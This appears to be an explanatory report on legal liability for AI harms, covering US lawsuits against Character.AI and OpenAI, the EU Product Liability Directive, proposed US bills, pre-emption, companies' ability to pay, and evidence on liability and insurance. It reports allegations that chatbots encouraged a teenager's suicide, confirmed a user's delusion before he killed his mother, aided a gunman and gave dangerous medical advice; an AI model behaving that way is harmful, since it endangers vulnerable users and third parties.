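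Conway also refused to dismiss the claims against Google. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied specialised computing services, and that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there. Google's employees had studied the technology's dangers, and Conway treated their reports as grounds for inferring that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. This seems to support Ramakrishnan's concern that a company that studies a risk creates evidence against itself. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

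### What makes a model defective?

Even if a model is a product, the victim must show that it was defective. Flaws in a single item, like the one in the burst bottle, probably matter little for AI models, because a developer normally serves identical copies to everyone.

Most arguments will be about design. Courts in many states weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Courts in other states ask whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. California lets a victim use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could be important for AI because many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are in California.

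A lawsuit over the suicide of another teenager, Adam Raine, shows how a lawyer might argue that a safer design was available. His parents allege that OpenAI already had technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a safer design was technically impossible.

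A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of its dangers. In Florida, such a claim fails if the victim did not read the warnings provided or already knew the risk. A company might therefore reduce what it owes its users by adding a prominent warning, without making its model safer. The warning would not help a stranger who is attacked by someone with the model's help.

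Product liability also has gaps that matter for safety. It usually requires a commercial sale or distribution, so Ramakrishnan thinks it would not cover harm from models while their developers are using them internally, from stolen models, or from many open-weight releases. Negligence law can cover all three, which is one of his main reasons for preferring it.

### When a user commits the crime

Many of the worst AI risks involve somebody using a model to attack other people. Defendants in such cases argue that the attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation. Most American courts reject this argument if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. But foreseeability is a flexible idea, according to the RAND primer. Some courts require the crime to have been especially easy to foresee, and others may not hold the defendant liable even then. States have disagreed about this in suits over the misuse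 of guns, and the primer says they might disagree about AI too.

Developers have made some crimes easier to foresee by discussing them. When a company publishes a report on whether its model could help make biological weapons, and installs safeguards to prevent this, a victim of such an attack can cite both as evidence that the company foresaw the danger. The company's best reply may be that no similar attack had happened before, but that reply gets weaker after each incident.

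A mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 has led to one of the first tests. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack, argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. First County Bank filed another suit in San Francisco in December 2025, over a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him.

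We may learn more about catastrophic misuse from these cases than from the suicide cases, because the people who died were not the ones using the model. They never agreed to OpenAI's terms, saw its warnings or had a chance to stop using ChatGPT.

In *Garcia*, the defendants made the related argument that they had no duty to prevent suicide, since the law normally imposes one only on people who have taken someone into their custody, such as a hospital. Conway agreed that they had no custody of Sewell. But under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it if they can control it. She held that releasing the app could create such a duty.

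Responsibility may be harder to assign for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, distinguishes cases where a person uses an agent purely as a tool, cases where the two plan together, and cases where the agent drifts into harm that nobody chose. Yao would leave the first to ordinary product liability, and draws on the law about people who act together to deal with the second. A 2025 California law, A.B. 316, already prevents defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously.

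### What courts have decided so far

| Case | Filed | Main allegations | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024, federal court in Florida | Defective design, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices | All but one claim survived in May 2025; settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025, state court in San Francisco | Wrongful death, strict product liability, negligence | Part of a coordinated group; still in preliminary stages in August 2026 |
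| Florida State University shooting | Federal court in Florida | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026 |
| State attorneys general against OpenAI | Florida in June 2026, eight more states in October | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe | Pending |

Conway dismissed only one claim in *Garcia*, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress on the mother. Character Technologies and Google then agreed to settle the case, along with four related suits in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, before a jury could weigh the evidence or an appeals court could review Conway's reasoning. Other companies therefore still have to guess what the law requires of them.

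In the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to sources of help such as crisis hotlines and people he trusted. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes this defence and predicts many more suits, partly because law firms are now advertising for clients.

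In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the cases, five of which involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still settling which lawyers would lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

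More recent suits involve medical advice. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). These suits involve physical harm, which negligence law covers. But if the claimants also rely on product liability, they will have to distinguish their cases from the mushroom case, because the harm they describe also came from bad information.

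Lawsuits by state attorneys general focus on what OpenAI told the public, so they may avoid some of the arguments about whether ChatGPT is a product. Tech Policy Press reported that eight attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

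The courts have decided very little. One federal judge has held that a chatbot app can be a product and that its developer can owe a duty to its users, but no verdict in these cases has required a developer to pay.

### The European Union's new rules

Europe has had product liability rules since 1985, and the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) explicitly extends them to software, including AI systems. Member states must meet an EU directive's requirements through their own laws, and they had two years to do so for this one. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. If a developer's update substantially modifies an older model, the new rules may apply to it.

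Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning after release, and whether it meets the relevant cybersecurity requirements.

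The directive helps victims get evidence from companies. If a victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. This last presumption resembles the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt.

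Courts must also presume that a defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. In cases so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The rule about complex cases may matter most for AI, since even a model's developer often cannot explain why the model produced a particular output.

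Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's network in 2027. Patients injured by the attack could sue the developer, and so could people who lost personal data such as family photographs. The hospital could not sue under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and people who lost only money could not claim either. The criminals' involvement would not reduce what the developer owes. But the patients would still have to show that the model was defective, and it isn't clear that being good at finding security flaws makes a model defective.

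Developers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. This defence could matter a great deal for AI because developers might use it for the kind of unexpected behaviour that safety researchers fear, though member states may remove it for some products. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and lets victims sue an importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

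The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people with claims under national negligence rules, including claims for financial loss or discrimination that product liability does not cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, though victims would still have had to prove the fault itself.

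The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses had complained that the proposal overlapped with the EU's AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive. People with these other kinds of claim therefore depend on the ordinary law of the country where they sue.

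### Proposals in the United States

American legislators have mostly proposed narrower changes. The table compares a bill that California's governor vetoed, a bill in the US Senate, and two model bills that campaigners wrote for states to adopt.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Mass casualties from weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and comparable harms | Reasonable care |
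| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, 2025) | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Harm from defective AI systems | Product liability |
| Future of Life Institute product liability bill (2026) | Developers, distributors and deployers of frontier models | Whatever the state's product liability law covers | Defect |
| Future of Life Institute strict liability bill (2026) | Developers of frontier models only | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability |

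S.B. 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, submit to audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state attorney general, not the victims, would have enforced these duties. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum would have been $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million in damage that the bill treated as a catastrophe. The attorney general could have sought damages in addition to the penalty.

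Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it should have considered whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting. Ordinary negligence law still applies in California, so the veto mostly spared companies a new duty to prepare and document safety measures in advance.

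The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published both of its bills in July 2026. It argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model (Future of Life Institute (2026) summarises the case). Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make contracts unenforceable if they require other companies to cover a developer's liability. A victim could recover the full loss from any company in the chain whose conduct contributed to the harm, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

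The same bill would declare that a frontier model is a product and that its harmful outputs are the product of the model. This would remove much of the uncertainty that Conway left by separating an app's design from the ideas within it. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how well the developer had tested it, whether its safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, and whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time. Developers would have to keep records of testing and incidents for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. That would give companies some reason to create evidence about their own risks, though they could still choose to investigate those risks less thoroughly.

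The bill would also apply to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model. Courts look for this kind of express wording before they apply a new law to an old release. The bill's factors for judging a defect resemble a list of reasonable precautions, so in practice it might differ less from negligence than its name suggests.

The institute's other bill, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), goes much further. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for any catastrophe their models caused. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempts deployers, universities and ordinary users. Developers that released a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

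Liability would change abruptly at the thresholds. If an accident kills 99 people and does no other serious damage, their families must prove negligence or a defect, but if it kills 100, the developer is liable for all the harm without such proof. The bill would count harm from a single event or over any 12-month period, so a long series of separate deaths might qualify. When courts decide that blasting is abnormally dangerous, they apply strict liability to small accidents as well as large ones. The institute's version spares developers from strict liability for everyday harms, but it would also give them less warning of what strict liability means for them before a disaster happens.

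The AI LEAD Act would give people harmed by AI a federal right to sue, based on product liability principles. A House Democrat released another draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for them to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither has become law. Some states have started with companion chatbots. California's S.B. 243, passed in 2025, lets people sue over certain injuries from these chatbots, and legislators in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for children.

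### Would Congress block state claims?

Tort law is mostly state law, so Congress could weaken it by passing federal law that overrides it, which is called pre-emption. The main federal AI safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators.

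Both would pre-empt state laws that seek to govern "frontier AI", such as California's S.B. 53, but leave child safety laws alone, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Anthropic's draft would pre-empt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An ordinary negligence suit doesn't obviously fall under any of these.

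Anthropic's draft would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote in a post quoted by Hashim that this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order restricting a dangerous model. Damages are a separate remedy, so a state could lose the power to stop a release and still make the developer pay for its results. After the criticism, Anthropic said that its pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

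The exact wording matters because the Supreme Court has read similar phrases differently. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising related to smoking and health. The Court held that this also blocked some damages claims, because a duty to pay damages is a kind of requirement. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a federal boat safety law displaced any state "law or regulation" that differed from federal standards. The Court held that this did not stop a man from suing the maker of the engine whose propeller had killed his wife.

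A federal law may block some lawsuits even if it has a clause expressly preserving them. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a woman hurt in a crash argued that her 1987 Honda should have had an airbag. The federal safety law preserved ordinary tort claims, but regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that her claim was barred because it conflicted with that choice. An AI developer that had passed a federal audit might similarly argue that a jury cannot hold it liable for skipping a test that the federal rules left optional.

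Both federal bills therefore seem less likely to pre-empt general negligence law than to pre-empt a new state liability law. The Future of Life Institute's bills apply only to frontier models. If a state adopted one of them, developers could argue that Congress had pre-empted it as a law governing frontier AI.

### What the companies want

Anthropic has been the most willing of the leading developers to accept liability, at least in principle. In a July 2024 letter about S.B. 1047, it asked California's legislators to cut back on enforcement that takes place before harm occurs and to rely more on holding companies responsible for catastrophes that do happen. It suggested an approach close to existing negligence law, in which the quality of a company's safety plan would help determine, after a catastrophe, whether the company had taken reasonable care.

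OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047 in an August 2024 letter, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed liability protections for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership, including pre-emption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Google argued in a submission the same month that developers often cannot see or control how customers use a model, and so should not be responsible when customers misuse it.

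Google's argument has some force when a customer builds its own product and knows far more than the developer about how people will use it. It is weaker when the misuse happens on the developer's own service, where the developer can monitor conversations and close accounts. If courts accepted the argument there too, victims of an attack could usually sue only the attacker, who is unlikely to have the money to compensate them.

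## What happens when the company cannot pay?

Victims can collect no more in damages than the defendant can pay. A defendant with too few assets to pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. Criminals who misuse AI models will often be judgment-proof, and so will some of the companies that supply the models. These companies have less incentive to prevent accidents, because they cannot lose more than they own.

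*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the standard model. A firm with assets A that causes harm h pays the smaller of the two, min(h, A). A firm with $30,000 therefore treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one.

Suppose the firm that might cause $100 million of harm is worth only $30 million. The table compares its expected costs with those of a firm that could pay in full.

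| Precaution | Chance of harm | Strict liability, firm can pay in full | Strict liability, firm worth $30m | Negligence, firm worth $30m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $3m | $3m |
| $2m | 5% | $7m | $3.5m | $2m |
| $6m | 4% | $10m | $7.2m | $6m |

Under strict liability, the $2 million precaution would save the poorer firm only $1.5 million, so the firm spends nothing. The chance of harm stays at 10%, and the victims bear most of the loss.

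Negligence works better here because the firm can escape liability altogether by spending $2 million, which saves it the full $3 million. Any firm with more than $20 million in assets will take reasonable care under a negligence rule, whereas under strict liability it would need more than $40 million. Shavell proved that the threshold is generally lower under negligence.

This complicates Weil's case for strict liability, which depends partly on discouraging risky launches. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay in full would drop the extra product launch worth $4 million, but the $30 million firm goes ahead without precautions, and society loses $6 million. Under negligence, the same firm launches with precautions, and society loses $3 million. Negligence loses this advantage if the court can't tell whether the firm took the precautions.

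A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance. With full cover, its premium and precautions would cost at least $7 million, but it expects to lose only $3 million if it stays uninsured. Most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

There is an opposite effect when the firm pays for precautions out of its own assets. It then has less left to lose in an accident, so victims bear part of the cost of the precautions. In the example, this lowers the strict liability threshold from $40 million to $38 million. Trout credits the point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and notes that the effect shrinks as accidents become rarer, so it would do little to prevent catastrophes.

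### Keeping assets out of reach

Some firms have few assets because they are small or new. Others can arrange their finances so that victims have little to claim, even if the owners are rich.

The simplest way for a company to limit what it can lose is to put the dangerous activity in a subsidiary. A parent company, like any other shareholder, normally risks only what it invests. If a company worth $10 billion gives a subsidiary $30 million and has it launch the product, the group faces the same incentives as the poorer firm in the table. Shavell noted that American states typically required no minimum capital to form a company, so the subsidiary could have even less.

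Victims also cannot have a firm's leased equipment sold to pay their damages, because it belongs to someone else. Anthropic leases most of its computing power, and Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Victims could not have those chips sold either, even though such deals have ordinary purposes, such as spreading the cost, and nothing suggests that Anthropic is trying to avoid liability.

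Secured debt can reduce the compensation available to victims. Suppose a firm owns a $100 million data centre, borrows $80 million against it, and pays the borrowed money to its shareholders. If the firm then causes a disaster, the lender has first claim on the data centre, leaving at most $20 million of its value for the victims. The lender has little reason to check the firm's safety practices, because the collateral protects its loan.

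Courts can sometimes reverse payments that a company made to cheat its creditors. They can also make shareholders pay a company's debts ("piercing the corporate veil"), but usually only when the owners have abused the company's separate legal status. Courts would probably uphold a normal subsidiary or lease if creditors challenged it.

### Which AI companies could pay $20 billion?

In his December 2025 article, Trout asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure because he thought it was about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

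Many AI start-ups plausibly could not pay the damages if they caused a disaster. Cohere had annualised revenue of about $100 million, and Mistral about $30 million. A start-up's main assets are often its software and staff, but software can be hard to sell in a bankruptcy and staff can leave. Trout was less sure that Anthropic and OpenAI would be unable to pay, because they might be able to raise the money if the disaster did not frighten their investors.

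Anthropic is now much richer. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus that the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, reports that it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at $131 billion. In November, the company announced that it had received $91.6 billion from the public sale and about $26 billion from a private sale to technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Added to Tully's lower figure, these proceeds bring the total to roughly $240 billion, twelve times the damages in Trout's test.

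The prospectus also shows an $80 billion loss for the first half of 2026, but this is a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay. Most of it came from notes that investors could exchange for shares. The notes gained value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss. The business itself brought in $3.93 billion in cash over the same six months. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

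Anthropic could have far less cash when a court orders it to pay for an accident than when the accident happens, because lawsuits take years and it has already committed to large purchases. Rijo reports that it has agreed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, over three times its cash. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion in total, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that spending.

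In a bankruptcy, victims would also have to compete with suppliers. Suppose Anthropic still had $240 billion but owed its suppliers $441 billion and accident victims $20 billion. If they all shared the money in proportion to their claims, the victims would get about 52 cents on the dollar. This is an extreme case, because suppliers could resell some of the computing power and claim less. But an accident that drove away customers could leave Anthropic unable to meet its commitments, even if it could easily have paid the damages on their own.

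OpenAI is harder to assess. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI therefore survived a one-year loss slightly larger than Trout's $20 billion, but investors may be less willing to fund compensation than operating losses, since compensation does nothing to build the business.

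xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Victims may not be able to claim that money if xAI is still a separate subsidiary. The largest technology companies could pay easily. Amazon's stake in Anthropic rose in value by about $50.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Amazon's accounts as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. However, the stake would lose much of its value if Anthropic caused a disaster.

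The leading developers therefore look much better able to pay $20 billion than they did in mid-2025, but none could pay for the worst harms under discussion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. $240 billion would cover 1.5% of that.

### Small deployers

Far more companies deploy AI models than train them, and many deployers are small. *LawAI Research Notes I* predicts that the company deploying a system will often have little capital compared with the harm it could cause. For example, a start-up with $2 million might deploy an AI agent that manages computer networks for hospitals. If the agent shuts down several hospitals and causes $100 million of harm, the start-up can pay only 2% of it.

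Victims may also be able to sue the model's developer. The start-up may have promised by contract to cover the developer's losses, but that doesn't change the rights of the victims, who never signed the contract. The promise is worth little if the start-up is bankrupt. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to check what its customers are doing and refuse those that take too many risks. But if courts accept Google's argument that developers should not be liable for what their customers do, the victims may have nobody else to sue.

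Companies' inability to pay weakens the argument that liability still works after a capability has spread. The earlier example of network break-ins assumed that any company a court could reach could also pay. If the capability spreads from a few rich developers to hundreds of small companies, a court may be able to reach most of them and still collect very little.

### Is a lack of assets the main problem?

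Trout concluded that a lack of assets is not the main reason that the leading AI companies take too little care. The result surprised him, because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He also contrasted his view with that of Weil, whose forthcoming article on the subject is called *Overcoming Judgment-Proofness*.

Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if OpenAI and xAI, the companies they run, had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. The standard model includes only a company's current assets, not its future profits or its leaders' other aims, such as winning a race that they believe will decide humanity's future.

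Racing competitors to market can make even a rich firm careless. Suppose the $2 million precaution also delays the product and costs the firm $4 million in profits, which go to a competitor. Society loses nothing from that transfer, so the precaution is still worth taking. But the firm would give up $6 million to avoid $5 million of expected liability, so it skips the precaution even though it could pay for any accident.

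Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the firm believes the chance of harm is 1% and the precaution would halve it, the firm expects to save only $500,000. Trout thinks that founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic and that investors reward them for taking large risks. Companies can quickly correct a mistaken belief about common accidents, but they may never get the chance with a rare catastrophe.

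Trout acknowledges that competition also encourages some kinds of safety work. Customers want models that don't make up facts, so a company that fixes this gains an advantage, but research on rare catastrophes brings no such reward. As evidence that companies neglect such research, Trout cites reports that they rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

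This evidence supports the claim that companies neglect catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show why they do. A company that could not pay for a catastrophe would also have little reason to study the risk of one. The two explanations can also reinforce each other. A start-up that expects to fail unless it beats its competitors has little to lose from a lawsuit, however much money it has now.

Trout's test also stops at $20 billion, the most he thinks insurers could cover. It shows that rich developers can pay for a large accident, but Weil is also concerned about much larger ones. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes mandatory insurance for training advanced systems as well as deploying them. Trout seems right about the richest companies and losses that insurers could cover, but a lack of assets is still a serious problem for small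 companies and for much larger losses.

### Making sure that someone can pay

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum amount of capital. If the law required $100 million, the $30 million firm could not operate without raising more money, and victims of an accident could recover in full. But as Shavell notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), such rules can wrongly exclude firms with few assets, including some that could afford the average harm they cause. The firm in the example could pay its expected harm, which is only $5 million with the $2 million precaution. A requirement of just over $40 million would make the firm take the precaution, but would leave almost $60 million of the harm from an accident unpaid.

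The law could instead make parent companies or investors pay. Shavell argues that this reduces risk if they have assets of their own and can control what the firm does. Parent companies usually meet both conditions, so making them liable would remove much of the advantage of using a subsidiary. Investors may have less control, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, includes non-voting shares. Making lenders liable could even increase the risk of an accident, because they would charge more interest to cover their liability, leaving the borrower with less to gain from avoiding one.

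Under a proposal published in Lawfare, if one leading developer could not pay in full for a catastrophe, its competitors would have to cover the rest, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. Trout doubts that this would be enough. American nuclear operators have had to share the cost of large accidents since 1975, but they created an effective system for policing each other only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

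Mandatory insurance restores the right incentive if the insurer can see the firm's precautions. The $30 million firm then spends $2 million on the precaution and drops the launch that was worth only $4 million. The firm needs enough money to pay the premium, but not to cover the whole loss.

Moral hazard remains a problem if the insurer cannot see which precautions the firm takes. An uninsured firm worth $60 million would take the $2 million precaution, because this saves it $3 million. With full cover at a fixed price, it would not. According to Trout, Weil would avoid this by having the insurance start only after the firm has used up its own assets. The firm would pay the first $60 million and the insurer the remaining $40 million, so the firm would still take the precaution.

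Economic theory supports conflicting conclusions about whether to require capital or insurance, according to Trout. Capital requirements may work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance requirements when the firm mainly controls how bad the accident will be. An AI developer can influence both, for example by testing a model before release and by shutting it down quickly if something goes wrong.

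The choice of remedy also depends on why companies are careless. Holding more capital would not correct a rich company's overconfidence, but a premium based on the insurer's own estimate of the risk could. Lower premiums for companies that take a precaution might not stop a race, since the firm in the earlier example would still lose more from the delay than it saved on premiums. The insurer would have to refuse to cover the firm unless it took the precaution, and competitors would have to face the same condition.

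Requiring Anthropic to hold $20 billion of cover would raise the amount it can pay by less than a tenth. But even $100 million of cover could determine whether a small deployer's victims receive anything close to full compensation.

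## Is there evidence that liability and mandatory insurance make firms safer?

Research on other industries suggests that liability and mandatory insurance can both make firms safer, though the evidence is better for insurance that charges riskier firms more. In Texas, small oil companies broke fewer pollution rules after the state made them buy insurance. In Michigan, fuel tanks leaked less often after private insurance replaced a public fund that charged every owner the same. The evidence on liability alone is more contradictory and comes mostly from studies of drivers and doctors.

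These studies usually compare accidents before and after a state changes its law, and use states that kept the old law to estimate what would have happened without the change. None is a controlled experiment, so the comparison can be misleading if something else changed at the same time, or if the state changed its law because its accidents were already unusual.

### Drivers who owe less

Massachusetts introduced no-fault car insurance in 1971, and by 1975 sixteen American states had it. Under a no-fault law, injured drivers claim from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if their injuries or costs pass a threshold. A careless driver therefore owes less for the harm he causes, so if liability makes people careful, no-fault laws should increase road deaths.

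Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, estimated that no-fault laws, which limit the right to sue after a crash, raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Their data covered every state from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could also have changed how people drive, so Cohen and Dehejia compared them with states that required insurance but left the right to sue intact. Crashes killed more than 40,000 Americans a year, so a 6% increase nationwide would have meant over 2,000 more deaths a year.

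Other researchers have disagreed about whether no-fault laws increase or reduce deaths. Landes found in 1982 that they increased deaths, but when Zador and Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data, they found the opposite. Two other teams found no significant effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, which covers all states from 1982 to 1994, found more fatal accidents under no-fault, even after allowing for the possibility that accident rates influenced which states adopted it. Studies of Quebec, Australia and New Zealand also found more deaths. On balance, liability probably deters some careless driving, but the estimates warrant caution because adding a few years of data reversed Landes's result.

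Liability could influence companies more than it influences drivers, although studies of drivers can't confirm this. Drivers have a good reason to be careful whatever the law says, because they may die in a crash, and few of them know much about liability law. The managers of an AI company face no physical danger if criminals use its model to rob strangers, and they have lawyers to tell them what the company might owe.

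### Doctors and malpractice reform

Many American states have limited what patients can win in malpractice suits, often by capping damages for pain and suffering. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan studied elderly patients with serious heart disease. Hospital spending fell by 5 to 9% relative to other states in those whose reforms directly reduced liability, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had led doctors to order extra treatment that did not make patients much safer. But the study covered only one group of patients, and its measures could have missed less serious mistakes.

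By contrast, Zabinski and Black (2022) found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* that preventable mishaps in hospitals gradually became more common in five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 than in states that made no such change. Five states is a small sample, and the hospital records they used don't capture every mistake.

The details of a liability rule may matter as much as its severity. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Currie and MacLeod used American birth records to study two reforms that helped defendants. Caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with more complications in childbirth. Limits on the rule that a victim could collect the whole award from any one of several defendants were associated with fewer complications. This may be because doctors have more reason to be careful when they, rather than a rich hospital, pay their share of the damages.

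This result is relevant to the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, which follows the old rule. A small deployer would have less reason to take care if a rich developer ended up paying. The bill allows the cost to be divided between them afterwards, but this would restore the deployer's incentive only if it could pay its share.

Malpractice studies may also understate how much liability can improve safety. American doctors usually carry insurance whose price depends mainly on their specialty and location. A doctor who becomes more careful may therefore save little, even if lawsuits are expensive.

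Reducing liability could even prevent accidents. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd point out that lower liability can make products that reduce risk, such as medicines and safety equipment, cheaper and easier to get. People who expect less compensation may also be more careful. Rubin and Shepherd found that several reforms, including caps on damages for pain and suffering, were associated with fewer accidental deaths. Many accidental deaths involve no one the victim could sue, so it is hard to know how much of the change the reforms caused. Even so, if liability delayed an AI model that finds security flaws before criminals do, it might cause some of the break-ins it is meant to prevent.

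### What compulsory car insurance did

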